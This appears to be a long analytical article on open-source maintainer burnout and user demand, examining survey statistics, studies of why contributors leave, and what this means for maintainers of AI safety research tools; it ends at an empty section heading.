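# Maintainer Burnout and User Demand in Open-Source Software, and What They Mean for AI Safety Research Tools

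## What maintainers do, and how demand outgrows them

Open-source software has public source code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Much of it began as a hobby, and much of the world's computing now depends on it. *The Labor of Maintaining and Scaling Free and Open-Source Software Projects* (Geiger, Howard and Irani, 2021) cites a survey of 950 large companies in which 95% called open source important to their infrastructure strategy. A project can have very few maintainers, the people who keep it working. In 2014, OpenSSL, an encryption library used by two-thirds of websites, turned out to contain Heartbleed, one of the worst security flaws in the history of the web. Its maintainers had long struggled to find the time and money to work on it.

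A maintainer is a person with the authority and the practical duty to review changes, answer users and release new versions of a software project. Maintainers usually have technical permission to change the project's official code, while everyone else can only propose changes. Geiger and colleagues interviewed 37 current and former maintainers in 2019 and 2020. In projects with few contributors, they usually found one person who led by doing most of the work, and many larger projects had such a primary maintainer too. One primary maintainer described the role as being "the person that tends to feel the most ownership for things that go wrong." The researchers chose interviewees for variety, not at random, so the interviews are more reliable evidence of what the work consists of than of how much the average maintainer does.

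### From arrival to closure

An imaginary library that reads data files has one maintainer and a few thousand users. A user upgrades to the latest version, finds that her program now crashes, and opens an issue, which is a public bug report, question, or feature request filed with the project. On GitHub, the website where many projects keep their code, anyone with an account can open an issue, and the project's front page shows visitors how many are open.

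The user's report amounts to "it crashes on my file". Before the maintainer can fix anything, he has to reproduce the crash on his own machine. For that he needs the same version of the library, perhaps the same operating system, and the file, which the user did not attach. He asks for what is missing, and she answers four days later, when he has to reread the thread to remember the problem. If she never answers, he has to decide how long to leave the issue open. Even if he gets the file and reproduces the crash, he still has to judge whether it is a bug. Geiger and colleagues describe a common point of friction in which the user experiences a fault but the maintainer sees the software doing what he built it to do. In that case the issue becomes user support, and he writes an explanation or a new paragraph for the manual. Some interviewees also thought a maintainer owed the user an acknowledgement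 within 24 or 48 hours, while others thought a week or more was acceptable.

Suppose the problem is a bug, and another user has already written a fix. That user submits it as a pull request, a proposed change to the project's code, which a maintainer must review and then accept or reject. The contributor has volunteered time and skill, but the maintainer now has more work. He reads the change line by line for mistakes, inefficiency and departures from the project's style, and he may send it back several times. The fix may stop the crash but slow down the processing of every other file. Even a sound fix may take the project in a direction he doesn't want, and then he has to turn down someone who meant well.

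The next step is testing. Many projects have a computer run a set of prepared tests on every pull request, a practice called continuous integration. In a 2016 survey that Geiger and colleagues cite, 40% of the 34,000 most popular projects on GitHub did this, as did 70% of the top 500. It reduces the reviewer's work, and one maintainer said that contributors take a rejection better from a machine than from a person. But somebody has to write the tests and keep them up to date, and there can be many. The Python language's standard mathematics library has 134 for the square root alone.

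Accepting the pull request does not yet fix the crash for the user, because she installs numbered releases. The maintainer has to gather the recent changes, describe them, check that nothing else has broken, and publish a new version. Then another user, whose program relied on the old behaviour, opens an issue, and support begins again. The original issue and pull request are closed, but the maintainer has to look after the new code for as long as the project lasts. Geiger and colleagues call this "free as in puppies", a phrase they borrow from research on citizen science.

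None of these tasks is unpleasant in itself. For a new project, the first request for help is a sign of success, and some of the people who ask for help later become contributors. The character of the work changes as the quantity grows. A project's review capacity is the number of issues and pull requests its maintainers can handle in a given time, and its backlog is everything they have received but not yet dealt with. Both figures leave out a good part of the labour. Geiger, Irani and colleagues' *The Visible and Invisible Work of Maintaining Free/Open-Source Software*, a summary of the same research project, lists recruiting, mentoring, managing money and settling conflicts among maintainers' tasks. It notes that much of this work happens outside the public code repository, while new features get most of the attention.

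### What burnout means

The World Health Organization's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) defines burnout as a syndrome understood to result from "chronic workplace stress" that has not been brought under control. Its three dimensions are exhaustion, growing mental distance from the job or cynicism about it, and reduced professional efficacy. This is narrower than everyday usage, which covers anything from a bad month to a change of career. The organization lists burnout in its international classification of diseases as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition. By this definition, a maintainer who leaves a project out of boredom, or because a new child takes up their evenings, has not burned out.

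The World Health Organization also reserves the word "burnout" for the occupational context. A strict reading might exclude unpaid maintainers. People who write about open source apply the definition to them anyway, as in *BurnRiSc* (Sanko, Tian and Guizani, 2026), a proposal for detecting burnout risk from public activity on GitHub. This extends the definition, but it seems reasonable because the tasks are the same whether or not anyone pays for them.

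Researchers usually measure burnout with a questionnaire, and the standard one is the Maslach Burnout Inventory, which Christina Maslach and Susan Jackson developed around 1981 for people in caring professions. *Understanding the burnout experience* (Maslach and Leiter, 2016) describes how the inventory's three scales later became exhaustion, cynicism and professional efficacy, so that it would suit any occupation. This general version has 16 items and takes 10 to 15 minutes, according to its publisher's page (Mind Garden, *MBI*). It is proprietary, which makes large studies of volunteers expensive.

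The Oldenburg Burnout Inventory is free. It also has 16 items, half worded positively and half negatively, but only two scales, exhaustion and disengagement. Disengagement here means distancing oneself from the work, which a person can do without quitting. Researchers dispute how separate the two scales are. In *Within- and between-person factor structure of the Oldenburg Burnout Inventory*, Gruszczynska, Basinska and Schaufeli (2021) had 235 employees of a public agency answer the eight negative items after work on ten consecutive working days. Exhaustion and disengagement correlated so strongly that the researchers considered a single scale more valid. So when a study reports that maintainers score high on both scales, the two scores may reflect the same thing.

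A high score on a burnout questionnaire is also not a diagnosis. In *Revitalising burnout research*, Demerouti and Bakker (2025) point out that the existing questionnaires were not designed to diagnose individuals and have had little validation on clinical patients. They also cite a count of at least 13 distinct definitions of burnout in publications between 1974 and 2019. Percentages of "burned-out" people from different surveys are therefore hard to compare, even setting aside differences in who responded.

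### Demands without resources

Job demands–resources theory is the usual explanation of burnout. Demands are the parts of a job that take effort and can strain people physically or psychologically, such as a heavy workload or conflicting instructions. Resources are whatever helps a person reach goals, develop and keep up their energy. According to the theory, people burn out when they face sustained demands without matching resources. Demerouti and colleagues tested this in *The job demands-resources model of burnout* (2001) on 374 people in human services, industry and transport, using both the workers' own reports and observers' ratings of their working conditions. High demands were associated mainly with exhaustion, and a lack of resources mainly with disengagement. The pattern was much the same in all three groups.

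The evidence that demands *cause* burnout is weaker than the theory's popularity suggests. Maslach and Leiter concede that researchers have rarely tested the causal claims directly and have mostly surveyed people at a single point in time. Later studies have followed workers over years, and Demerouti and Bakker, who helped develop the theory, think the pooled results support it. They add that only experiments that change people's demands or resources could prove causality, and that such experiments are very rare.

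Following the theory, Sanko and colleagues call open source "close to a worst case" for burnout because it combines unlimited demands with few resources. Users of a free library can make a request with almost no effort, whereas a company's customers pay for support or at least wait on the telephone for it. Maintainers have no manager to move work from an overloaded person to an idle one, no organization to notice when somebody is flagging, and often no pay. Open Source Guides, a website of advice for people who run projects, reports similar themes from a workshop with 40 maintainers, including too little time, working alone, and users who write only when something breaks.

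That argument is plausible, but it rests on the structure of the work rather than on measurement. It also leaves out control, a resource that maintainers have an unusual amount of. Maslach and Leiter list lack of control over one's work among six areas of risk, along with workload, reward, community, fairness and values, but volunteers have a great deal of formal control. They can ignore an issue, refuse a feature or walk away, and nobody can dismiss them for it. Maintainers may not feel able to use this freedom, though (the workshop's themes also included "not saying 'no'"), and some do the work as part of a paid job and have a manager. The theory fits best for the unpaid primary maintainer of a popular project, and less well the more a maintainer's situation differs from that.

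### How a queue overflows

Overload tends to arrive suddenly, and the simplest model in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, helps to explain why. Items arrive at some average rate, and one person works through them at some higher average rate. The mean time from an item's arrival to its completion, waiting included, is then

mean time to completion = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

with both rates in items per week and the answer in weeks. Suppose a maintainer has the capacity for 40 items a week.

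| Arrivals per week | Capacity in use | Mean time to completion | Mean number of open items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 75% | 0.1 week | 3 |
| 36 | 90% | 0.25 week | 9 |
| 39 | 97.5% | 1 week | 39 |
| 40 or more | all of it | no finite value | grows without limit |

When weekly arrivals rise 30%, from 30 to 39, the mean time to completion rises tenfold because arrivals are uneven. In a quiet week the maintainer runs out of items, and he cannot save the spare hours for later. In a bad week 50 items arrive and ten are left over. If a normal week brings 30 items, he has room for ten more and clears the leftovers in about a week. If it brings 39, he has room for only one more, so clearing them takes about ten weeks, and another bad week may well come in that time. Above 40 arrivals a week, the leftovers never clear. At 44, the backlog grows by an average of four items a week, or about 200 a year.

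A small loss of capacity lengthens delays just as a rise in demand does. With 36 arrivals a week, a fall in capacity from 40 items to 37 raises the mean time from a quarter of a week to a full week. Maslach and Leiter report that burnout lowers the productivity of people who stay in their jobs, so a tired maintainer could work more slowly and let the backlog grow, which would tire the maintainer further. This loop is an inference from the arithmetic, and no one has observed it there.

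The formula depends on assumptions that no real project meets. It assumes that items arrive at random and independently of one another, and that handling times are also random, with many short ones and a few very long ones. It also assumes that one maintainer handles everything at a constant pace and that nobody ever abandons an item. In practice, issues bunch together after a release, which makes waits longer. Users also give up, and maintainers close old issues unread, so real backlogs do not grow without limit. A team that shares the work has shorter queues than one person with the same load. The figure of 40 is made up for the example, and the table is not suitable for forecasting a particular project's delays. The general pattern is more reliable than the numbers. Delay grows slowly while there is spare capacity and very fast once it is gone.

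A second maintainer can share the work, but new maintainers normally get full control of the code, so the first one has to trust them. Geiger and colleagues heard of a solo maintainer, short of time, who gladly accepted help from a stranger, who then added code that secretly used the users' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Automated testing can create delays of its own. In 2017 each pull request to the Rust programming language set off more than 126,000 tests across 20 configurations, each configuration took two hours of computing time, and contributors could wait days for their turn. Rules and templates for filing issues reduce the number that come in, but someone has to write and enforce them, and overloaded maintainers tend to put that off. The researchers call the result of such postponement "scalar debt".

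### Safety research tools

Safety research tools are shared software for studying AI systems or testing their safety. Some are interpretability libraries, such as TransformerLens, which researchers use to inspect and alter the computations inside a language model. Others, such as Inspect Evals, are collections of ready-made tests of what models can do and how they behave. Their users include students, university groups, independent researchers, AI companies and government institutes. Like other open-source maintainers, the people who maintain these tools have to reproduce bugs, question the users who report them, review and test changes, publish releases and provide support. New AI models add to this work because users want the tools to support them. If a small team falls behind, a researcher who hits a bug has to wait, patch a private copy or drop the experiment. A bug that nobody has had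 time to investigate is worse. A faulty file-reading library often crashes the program, which alerts the user, but an evaluation that scores answers wrongly still produces a number, which can end up in a paper or in a decision about whether a model is safe to release.

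## What surveys of working maintainers report

Job demands–resources theory implies that many maintainers should be worn out, and surveys are the obvious way to check. Tidelift surveyed maintainers in early 2021, late 2022 and mid-2024. The company pays maintainers to follow certain security and maintenance practices and sells businesses information about those maintainers' software. Its surveys are the source of two statistics that writers on open source often repeat, that 60% of maintainers have quit or considered quitting and that 44% are burned out. The first is close to what respondents said, but the second omits which group of maintainers Tidelift was counting.

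### Tidelift's three surveys

In *Take the first global open source maintainer survey*, Josh Simmons of Tidelift invited anyone who actively maintained a project to answer, and asked readers to share the link. Respondents got argyle socks, or custom shoes if they already worked with Tidelift or successfully applied to. The invitation listed some of the questions, including "Have you ever considered quitting, and if so, why?", so people knew the survey covered quitting before they decided whether to take part.

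Tidelift counted 378 respondents. In *Finding #5*, one of the company's posts on the results, Chris Grams (2021) reports that 59% had quit or considered quitting "maintaining a project". The share was over two-thirds among maintainers with more than ten projects. That may be a sign of overload, but the question had no time limit, and people with more projects have had more chances to consider quitting one. Grams adds that "only a quarter of them" did quit, which is about 15% of respondents if he means a quarter of the 59%, or 25% if he means a quarter of all respondents.

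Tidelift (2023) recruited people for the second survey through its email lists and social media in November and December 2022. It kept the answers of 339 people who maintained at least one project and had completed most of the questions. Of these, 22% said they had quit maintaining a project, 36% had considered quitting and 43% had done neither (figures are rounded). Those who had quit or considered it could select any number of reasons from a list. The most common were other priorities in life and work (54%), loss of interest (51%), burnout (44%) and too little pay (38%, up from 32% in 2021).

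Tidelift also asked all respondents what they disliked about being a maintainer. The most common answers were added personal stress (54%), too little or no pay (52%), loneliness (42%), and requests to comply with requirements they had no time for (38%). The next most common was "Users are too demanding and expect too much of me" at 37%, almost the same as in 2021 (36%).

More than 400 maintainers answered the third survey, though Tidelift did not say in its announcement how it had recruited them. This time 60% had quit or considered quitting. Grams reports in *Almost half of maintainers feel underappreciated and like the work is thankless* that half disliked the lack of pay and 48% felt underappreciated or found the work thankless, up from 40% in 2021. He quotes complaints about demanding users but gives no percentage for them. User entitlement and demands were among the main themes when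 respondents explained their choices in their own words. One maintainer described users who ask why he hasn't merged a fix and declare the project dead, while he has debts, a full-time job, a young family, a parent who has just died and a wife with a serious medical problem.

### Whose 44%?

Tidelift asked only people who had quit or considered quitting for their reasons. Its report and *Maintainer burnout is real*, a separate post by Grams on the same results, both state this. The 44% is therefore a share of the 58% who had quit or considered quitting, not of all maintainers who answered.

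The report's charts give conflicting numbers of respondents. One gives 349 for the quitting question in late 2022, which is more than the 339 people whose answers Tidelift analysed. Another reverses the labels, giving 349 for 2021 and 265 for late 2022. Those must be the right numbers for the quitting question, but they appear on the chart of reasons, where 265 would mean that everybody who answered the quitting question also gave reasons. A further question settles how many did. Tidelift asked the same group what support might have kept them on their projects, and 153 people (58% of 265) answered. Out of 153, about 67 people ticked "I was experiencing burnout", or roughly a quarter of the 265 who had answered the quitting question.

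The table compares the main reasons in the first two surveys. The last column gives the late-2022 figures as approximate shares of everyone who answered the quitting question, including those who had never thought of quitting.

| Reason for quitting or considering it | Early 2021 | Late 2022 | Late 2022, share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other things in life and work took priority | 60% | 54% | 31% |
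| Lost interest | 45% | 51% | 29% |
| Burnout | 50% | 44% | 25% |
| Not paid enough to make it worthwhile | 32% | 38% | 22% |
| Took too much time | 44% | 36% | 21% |
| Did not enjoy the work | 31% | 34% | 20% |
| Overwhelmed by demands from users | 28% | 27% | 16% |

In Tidelift's late-2022 survey, the percentages on the full list add up to about 3.6 reasons per respondent. A maintainer who selected burnout had probably selected two or three other reasons too, and Tidelift did not ask which mattered most. The totals also don't show whether the people overwhelmed by users were the same people who reported burnout.

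### How three numbers became one finding

The blog post *Open source maintainers need to go in with open eyes* gives the statistics as they are usually quoted: 60% of maintainers are unpaid, 60% have quit or considered quitting, and 44% "cite burnout specifically". The first two figures match the mid-2024 survey. The third is from late 2022 and covers only those who had quit or considered quitting, but anyone reading the sentence would assume all three figures describe the same group.

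The tianpan.co article *60% of OSS Maintainers Are Unpaid, 44% Report Burnout*, which discusses the state of open source in 2026, changes what the 44% figure means within a single page. It first correctly presents the figure as the share of people who gave burnout as a reason for leaving or considering leaving. By the end, this has become "60% unpaid. 44% burned out", followed by a complaint that the numbers stay the same year after year. They stay the same because people are citing the same survey. Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* makes that survey easier to mistake for a new one. Sonar, a software company, reposted Tidelift's account of the late-2022 results, keeping the words "this year's survey" but omitting the year.

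The quitting figure has also changed in retelling. *Open Source Developers Are Exhausted, Unpaid, and Ready to Walk Away*, published by It's FOSS, says "60% of OSS maintainers considered leaving entirely", but Tidelift had asked about quitting *a* project. In late 2022, 84% of its respondents maintained more than one project, so most of them could quit one and remain maintainers. Tidelift kept answers only from people who still maintained something, so the 22% who had quit a project had not left maintenance altogether.

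The 60% figure for unpaid maintainers also needs care because it comes from a question about how maintainers see their role, which Grams describes in *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work*. In 2024, 16% chose "unpaid hobbyist" and did not want pay, while another 44% chose it but would have liked some. (This 44% is a different figure from the one cited earlier and from the 44% of respondents in late 2022 who had no co-maintainer.) When Tidelift asked about sources of income in late 2022, only 46% said they received nothing for maintenance, although 60% had called themselves unpaid hobbyists. A fifth of those self-described hobbyists had some income from maintenance, probably too little to change how they saw themselves.

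The two groups behind the 60% figures may also overlap only partly. If 60% of maintainers are unpaid and 60% have quit or considered quitting, anywhere from 20% to 60% could be in both groups.

### Intel and the Linux Foundation

Intel also surveyed open-source developers, between December 2023 and January 2024, and received 666 responses. It reports that "the majority of survey respondents (45%)" named maintainer burnout as their top challenge, with documentation and onboarding next at 41%. Forty-five per cent is not a majority, though Intel's *Maintainer Burnout is a Problem* repeats the phrase. The two figures also add up to 86%, which would leave only 14% for all the other answers if each respondent had chosen one. More likely, respondents could pick several, and they picked burnout most often.

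The larger problem is that Intel surveyed developers in general, 9% of whom had never contributed to an open-source project. A developer whose pull request has been waiting for months may well name maintainer burnout as a challenge without being a maintainer or having asked one. Respondents also had reason to care about burnout, since they ranked a maintainer's responsiveness second only to an acceptable licence when choosing a project to get involved in. The 45% is evidence that people who use and contribute to open source believe burnout is a serious problem, but it does not measure the same thing as Tidelift's 44%.

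*Open source maintainers*, from the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many large open-source projects, is not an independent check either, because it draws on Tidelift's surveys as well as a 2020 survey of contributors. It reports that nearly three-quarters of respondents in both had full-time jobs, whereas Tidelift's table for late 2022 gives 64%. On either figure, most respondents maintained software on top of another job or as part of one, which helps explain why "other priorities" heads the list of reasons.

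The same article cites a study of 50 leading packages in which 136 developers had added more than 80% of the new code. Tidelift counted each respondent once, however many users their library had, so its percentages could be accurate for maintainers in general and still be wrong for the few people the most widely used software depends on.

The mid-2024 figures are more than two years old. The Linux Foundation's survey of October 2026 mainly concerns AI-generated contributions. Miranda Heath, who directs the research non-profit Software Stewardship Lab, produced a report on burnout in open source in 2025. According to *Opinionated summary of the report on Burnout in Open Source Software Communities*, she used interviews, earlier research and more than 50 pieces written by maintainers. These sources are better for finding causes than for estimating how common burnout is. Heath (2026) describes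 a follow-up study, then still under way, of how AI coding makes burnout worse or might relieve it.

### Testing the evidence

Tidelift's respondents chose themselves, and there is no good way to know which way this biases the results. People with a grievance may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about quitting, but exhausted people may delete it. If maintainers who would cite burnout were twice as likely to respond as others, the quarter of respondents who cited it in late 2022 would correspond to about 14% of maintainers. If they were half as likely to respond, it would correspond to 40%. Both assumptions are hypothetical but plausible.

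Surveys of working maintainers exclude people who have stopped maintaining anything, though other researchers have surveyed some of them. If burnout makes people leave for good, these surveys will understate it.

Respondents also selected "I was experiencing burnout" from a list. Nobody in these surveys completed the Maslach or Oldenburg inventory, and Tidelift did not ask how long the exhaustion had lasted. Some respondents may have meant the syndrome, and others a few difficult months. Their answers are still some evidence of how they understood their own reasons, but the 44% is not a rate of burnout as psychologists use the term.

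The options listed in a survey can affect its results. The share of maintainers who disliked the added stress rose from 45% in 2021 to 54% in late 2022, then fell to 43% in 2024. Tidelift had dropped the option about feeling underappreciated from the late-2022 list and later restored it, and Grams thinks this is why the stress figure moved. Maintainers who would have chosen the missing option apparently chose stress instead.

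Changes in the reasons for quitting are no more reliable. About 200 people answered in 2021 and 150 in late 2022, so the fall in burnout from 50% to 44% and the rise in complaints about pay from 32% to 38% could both be chance, even if the samples had been random. The samples also differed in age. According to Tidelift, maintainers under 26 made up 25% of the first, 12% of the second and 10% of the third. The quitting figure still barely moved, at 59%, 58% and 60%. This is some evidence that it isn't a fluke, but if Tidelift recruited people in similar ways each time, the same bias could have affected all three surveys.

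Tidelift sells the work of paid maintainers, so it benefits from news that unpaid ones are unhappy. Its 2024 announcement led with the finding that paid maintainers do more security work. By Tidelift's count, about 30% of respondents in each survey were its own partners, who had already chosen to take money for maintenance and are hardly neutral on whether pay matters. Tidelift's business affects what it asked, whom it reached and which results became headlines, though this doesn't mean that anyone altered the answers.

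Some of the results deserve more trust, however, because they are inconvenient for Tidelift. Pay ranked only fourth among the reasons for quitting. When the company asked what might have kept people on their projects, 56% chose more income, but 64% chose at least one of two options for getting help from another experienced maintainer.

### What survives

The surveys show that burnout is not confined to a few famous cases. Dozens of people who were still maintaining software in late 2022 named it as a reason they had quit a project or thought of quitting one, and about a hundred gave a similar answer in 2021. Because of the objections about sampling, however, these responses can't reliably establish whether such people make up 10%, 25% or 40% of maintainers.

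Maintainers cited other priorities and loss of interest at least about as often as burnout. A project is in just as much trouble when its primary maintainer leaves for a new job as when she leaves from exhaustion, but shielding her from users would not have stopped her from taking the job.

The evidence on user demand is more modest than the quotations suggest. In both surveys that give a figure, over a third of respondents disliked how much users expected of them. But only about one in six of those who answered the quitting question in late 2022 cited being overwhelmed by users' demands as a reason they had quit or considered quitting. User demand may do more harm indirectly, by taking up time or making the work feel thankless, in which case respondents would have chosen those reasons instead.

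The surveys also suggest that maintainers have little time to spare. In late 2022, 77% of unpaid maintainers who would have liked pay spent ten hours a week or less on maintenance, as did 93% of those who did not want pay. In 2024, 61% of unpaid maintainers worked alone, compared with 26% of paid ones. Grams says he cannot tell whether pay causes this difference, since projects with more maintainers may be larger and find money more easily. Either way, a lone maintainer with ten hours a week has very little time for review, and a single difficult bug can use up most of it.

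## What people who stopped maintaining say

Surveys of working maintainers can't show why people stop for good. Other researchers have asked people who did stop, mostly by e-mailing them a few open questions. These former maintainers cited new jobs, lack of time, waning interest and software that was no longer needed. They rarely mentioned burnout, which is odd given how often Tidelift's respondents named it.

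### Abandoned projects

Coelho and Valente (2017), in *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail*, started from the 5,000 most popular projects on GitHub and picked out 542 that had gone a year without a commit (a recorded change to the code) and 76 whose README, the file that introduces a project, declared them abandoned. They e-mailed 414 owners or main contributors of the inactive projects and got 118 replies. They took another 36 answers from README files, for a total of 154.

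In the e-mail, the researchers asked "Why did you stop maintaining the project?" and let people answer in their own words. They did not mention failure, because a developer who had learned a lot from an abandoned project might not consider it a failure. They later classified a project as failed if its developer had stopped maintaining it, had no plans to resume and did not consider it complete, or if its documentation described it as deprecated for some reason other than completion. They dropped four projects belonging to organizations because, in each, the person who cited lack of time or interest had made less than half the commits, so colleagues could have taken over. That left 104 failed projects.

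| Reason for stopping | Among 154 answers | Among 104 failed projects |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger competitor appeared | 30 | 27 |
| Lack of interest | 30 | 18 |
| Lack of time | 27 | 18 |
| Project was obsolete | 21 | 20 |
| Project was finished | 17 | excluded |
| Outdated technology | 16 | 14 |
| Code too hard to maintain | 7 | 7 |
| Conflicts among developers | 3 | 3 |
| Legal problems | 2 | 2 |
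| Acquisition by a company | 2 | 1 |
| Lack of expertise | 1 | 0 |
| High demand from users | 1 | 0 |

Coelho and Valente do not list burnout among the reasons. User pressure appears once, from a developer who complained mostly of "trivial and meaningless issues". Another developer, the only maintainer of a project, did not have enough time for its many feature requests. Coelho and Valente classified that answer as lack of time, but it describes demand exceeding review capacity equally well. They also classified a developer whom the project's corporate owner had fired under lack of interest. The categories are broad, and the researchers admit that others might have drawn them differently.

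The competitors, at least, are easy to verify. Google competed with seven of the failed projects and Apple with five, usually by building the same feature into its own platform. But node.io was declared unmaintained four years after its competitor appeared, so the competitor was probably not the only reason.

The failed projects had a median of 18 open issues and 5 open pull requests. Among those that failed for reasons to do with their developers (lack of time, lack of interest or conflict), the medians were 43 and 11. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, and issues also pile up after a maintainer leaves, so the higher medians are only weak evidence of overload. In five failed projects, volunteers had offered to join as core developers, but the owners either did not reply or did not accept. Tidelift's respondents often wanted help from another experienced maintainer,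 which is not the same as an offer from a stranger.

### Contributors who left GitHub

In *Why do People Give Up FLOSSing?* (FLOSS stands for free/libre and open-source software), Miller, Widder and colleagues (2019) looked for people who had stopped all public activity on GitHub, because a project can become obsolete while its developer happily moves on to another. They chose contributors who had made at least 100 commits in each of three consecutive half-years and then no more than five in the next. They invited 702 people to answer one open question about why they had cut back, and received 151 usable answers.

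Respondents often gave several reasons, which the researchers sorted into 17 categories under three headings. The most common occupational reasons were a new job that didn't support open-source work (37 mentions), a change of role or project (25) and leaving a job that had involved open source (16). The social reasons included loss of interest (24), personal reasons that left no time (23) and lack of peer support (16). The technical reasons included moving work to private repositories (12) and changing platform (10), so some people counted as disengaged may have been programming as much as before, where the researchers couldn't see it. The counts for the three headings are 138 occupational, 78 social and 39 technical, which add up to 255, though the paper's text gives a total of 239.

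None of the 17 categories is burnout. Five cover lack of time: new job, existing job, school, personal life and unspecified. Together they have 75 mentions, twice as many as the most common single reason. The paper quotes a respondent who called the support burden "a good problem to have" but said that it reduced productivity and sometimes motivation. *Sustaining Maintenance Labor for Healthy Open Source Software Projects through Human Infrastructure* (Linåker, Link and Lumbard, 2024) cites Miller and colleagues for the claim that growing demands can burn maintainers out and make them abandon their projects. Miller and colleagues support that claim with quotations from respondents and blog posts but give no count.

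Miller and colleagues then used public activity data and CVs to compare 103 of the people who had left with 103 who had stayed active. Their statistical model estimates how much each factor multiplies the risk of leaving when the other factors stay the same. This multiplier is called a hazard ratio, and a ratio above 1 means a higher risk.

| Factor | Hazard ratio | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
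| Started or left a job or course in the past year | 2.48 | yes |
| Worked in office hours more than average | 2.20 | yes |
| Did more support work than average | 1.43 | no |
| Larger team | 1.17 | no |
| Listed an organization on their profile | 0.92 | no |
| More popular project | 0.86 | yes |
| More activity overall | 0.36 | yes |

(The ratios for team size, popularity and activity are per unit on the researchers' own scales, so their sizes can't be compared with the others. The model also allowed a job change to matter more or less for people who kept office hours. Strictly, 2.48 is the figure for people who worked more at nights and weekends, and 2.20 is for people who had not changed jobs.)

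The result for support work, measured as the share of a person's activity spent handling issues and pull requests, bears most directly on user demand. The researchers found no significant effect, but their sample was small. The standard error in the paper implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 2.4, so the true effect could be anything from a slightly lower risk to a more than doubled one. The finding on popularity is firmer and counts somewhat against the idea that users drive people away, since popular projects have more users. However, popular projects also bring recognition and sometimes money, and the sample would have excluded anyone whom users overwhelmed within the first year.

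The sample also leaves out maintainers who left gradually. Someone who made 120 commits in one half-year, 60 in the next and 20 in the one after that would never have received the e-mail. If exhausted people tend to cut back gradually while people with new jobs stop abruptly, the study would find many people who left for new jobs and few who left because of exhaustion.

### Breaks and permanent departures

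Someone who has stopped may start again. Iaffaldano, Steinmacher and colleagues interviewed six developers by text chat for *Why do developers take breaks from contributing to OSS projects?* (2019) and distinguished "sleeping" developers from "dead" ones. Sleeping developers stop writing code but still comment, review or answer messages, and others expect them back, while dead ones have stopped participating entirely.

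The reasons for the two states overlapped so much that the researchers couldn't tell from a reason which state would follow. Exams, illness, a new baby, money trouble or a quarrel could lead to either. The researchers had no category for exhaustion, and the closest mention of it was a remark that personal problems can take away one's "humor to contribute". All six interviewees were active developers, so much of what they said about permanent departure was about other people.

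Two of their accounts show how maintainers' workload can make developers look inactive. One developer had sent a project about 60 commits in several pull requests, heard nothing, and decided not to put in more time for now. The maintainers' backlog had worn out a contributor. A second developer had moved from writing code to sorting issues, reviewing changes and mentoring newcomers. People can look inactive if only their commits are counted, even when maintenance takes up most of their time.

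The same researchers later tried the scheme on thirteen other developers. Some found "dead" too negative, and some complained that "sleeping" ignored work other than coding. In *Will You Come Back to Contribute?* (Calefato, Gerosa and colleagues, 2021), the states became "non-coding" and "gone", with an "inactive" state in between. The study covered 538 core developers in 18 organizations on GitHub, all of whom had taken at least one break. About 45% had disengaged completely from a project for at least a year. Developers who paused had a 35% to 55% chance of becoming active again, which fell to 21% to 26% once the break had lasted a year. Some people who decide to move on evidently do come back, contrary to what one of the six earlier interviewees had thought. Of the 118 developers who replied to Coelho and Valente, 18 planned to revive their projects, so a survey sent a year after someone's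 last commit will reach some people who are only taking a break.

### Research software

The newer studies come from scientific software, where many contributors are researchers who build tools for their own work. In *Advancing Sustainable Communities in Scientific OSS*, Sun, Patil and colleagues (2025) surveyed 80 people who had stopped contributing to Astropy, a family of 51 astronomy packages. Fifty-three said their focus had shifted, typically because they had graduated, changed field or left academia. Fifteen said the software was stable and already did what they needed. One had left over a disagreement about the project's direction, and again nobody was coded as burned out.

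This is weak evidence about maintainers, because a single accepted commit was enough to qualify. The researchers also required everyone to be active in another open-source project, which excludes people who had quit open source altogether. They classified the reasons for leaving using Miller and colleagues' categories, which don't include burnout, though they added a few of their own.

For *Invisible Labor* (2025), Lange, Gibson and colleagues interviewed 19 contributors, mostly leaders and long-term members of grant-funded projects. Those who had left had lost their funding, turned to better-paid work, moved to other projects or found that nobody needed their services any more. Lange and colleagues add that a project's demands, combined with unpaid and unrecognized work such as organizing and mentoring, had led some of them to leave open source, but don't say how many. One participant's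 project had always had enough contributors but too few maintainers and reviewers to deal with them.

### Where the burnout went

These results partly agree with the surveys of working maintainers, since Tidelift's respondents also put other priorities and loss of interest ahead of burnout. The remaining difference to explain is that burnout was a common answer in Tidelift's survey but is missing from the categories here.

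The form of the question surely explains part of the difference. Tidelift offered a list of reasons that included burnout, and its respondents ticked about 3.6 each in late 2022. Coelho and Valente offered no list and found barely more than one reason per answer, while Miller and colleagues found about 1.6. Someone who was tired for a year and then took a new job can tick both reasons on a list, but will probably mention only the job in a two-line reply to a stranger's e-mail.

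The surveys also sampled different groups. More than half of the Tidelift respondents who gave reasons had only considered quitting. Exhaustion may be a common reason to think about leaving, whereas a new employer can end someone's involvement before they have thought about it. The survey of abandoned projects is also bound to include more obsolete and superseded software than a survey of people who still maintain a project.

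"No time" could also be a polite or partial account of exhaustion. Both research teams warn that respondents may have withheld their real reasons, and Miller and colleagues note that this is a common worry in research on why employees quit. "Lost interest" is also ambiguous, because growing distance from the work is one dimension of burnout. In the 2017 study, the share attributed to burnout would be close to zero if none of the answers citing lack of time or interest concealed it, and at most 37% if all of them did. The true share is presumably somewhere in between, but it can't be determined from the replies.

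People may be franker with someone they know. *Addressing OSS Community Managers' Challenges in Contributor Retention* (Feng, Kimura and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with six open-source community managers. One said that when she writes to contributors who have gone quiet, nine times out of ten they reply and explain why. Another had seen very committed people who "definitely have burnt out". This is second-hand, and the manager may have meant the word loosely, but it is some evidence that the e-mail surveys missed some burned-out contributors.

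The effect of memory is harder to assess. Many of the developers in the 2017 study were explaining a decision at least a year old, and a new job or a rival product from Google is easier to recall than a mood. But Miller and colleagues contacted people who had left within the past year, and their study had no burnout category either, so fading memory is unlikely to fully explain the absence of burnout.

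Job changes are more than an excuse for leaving, since they show up in people's CVs and predicted departure in a comparison with people who had stayed. But they aren't necessarily the whole cause. An exhausted maintainer may look for a new job, or use one as a reason to give up a project that had become a burden. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to measure exhaustion while people are still maintaining software, and then track who leaves.

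## Interviews and first-person accounts of support work

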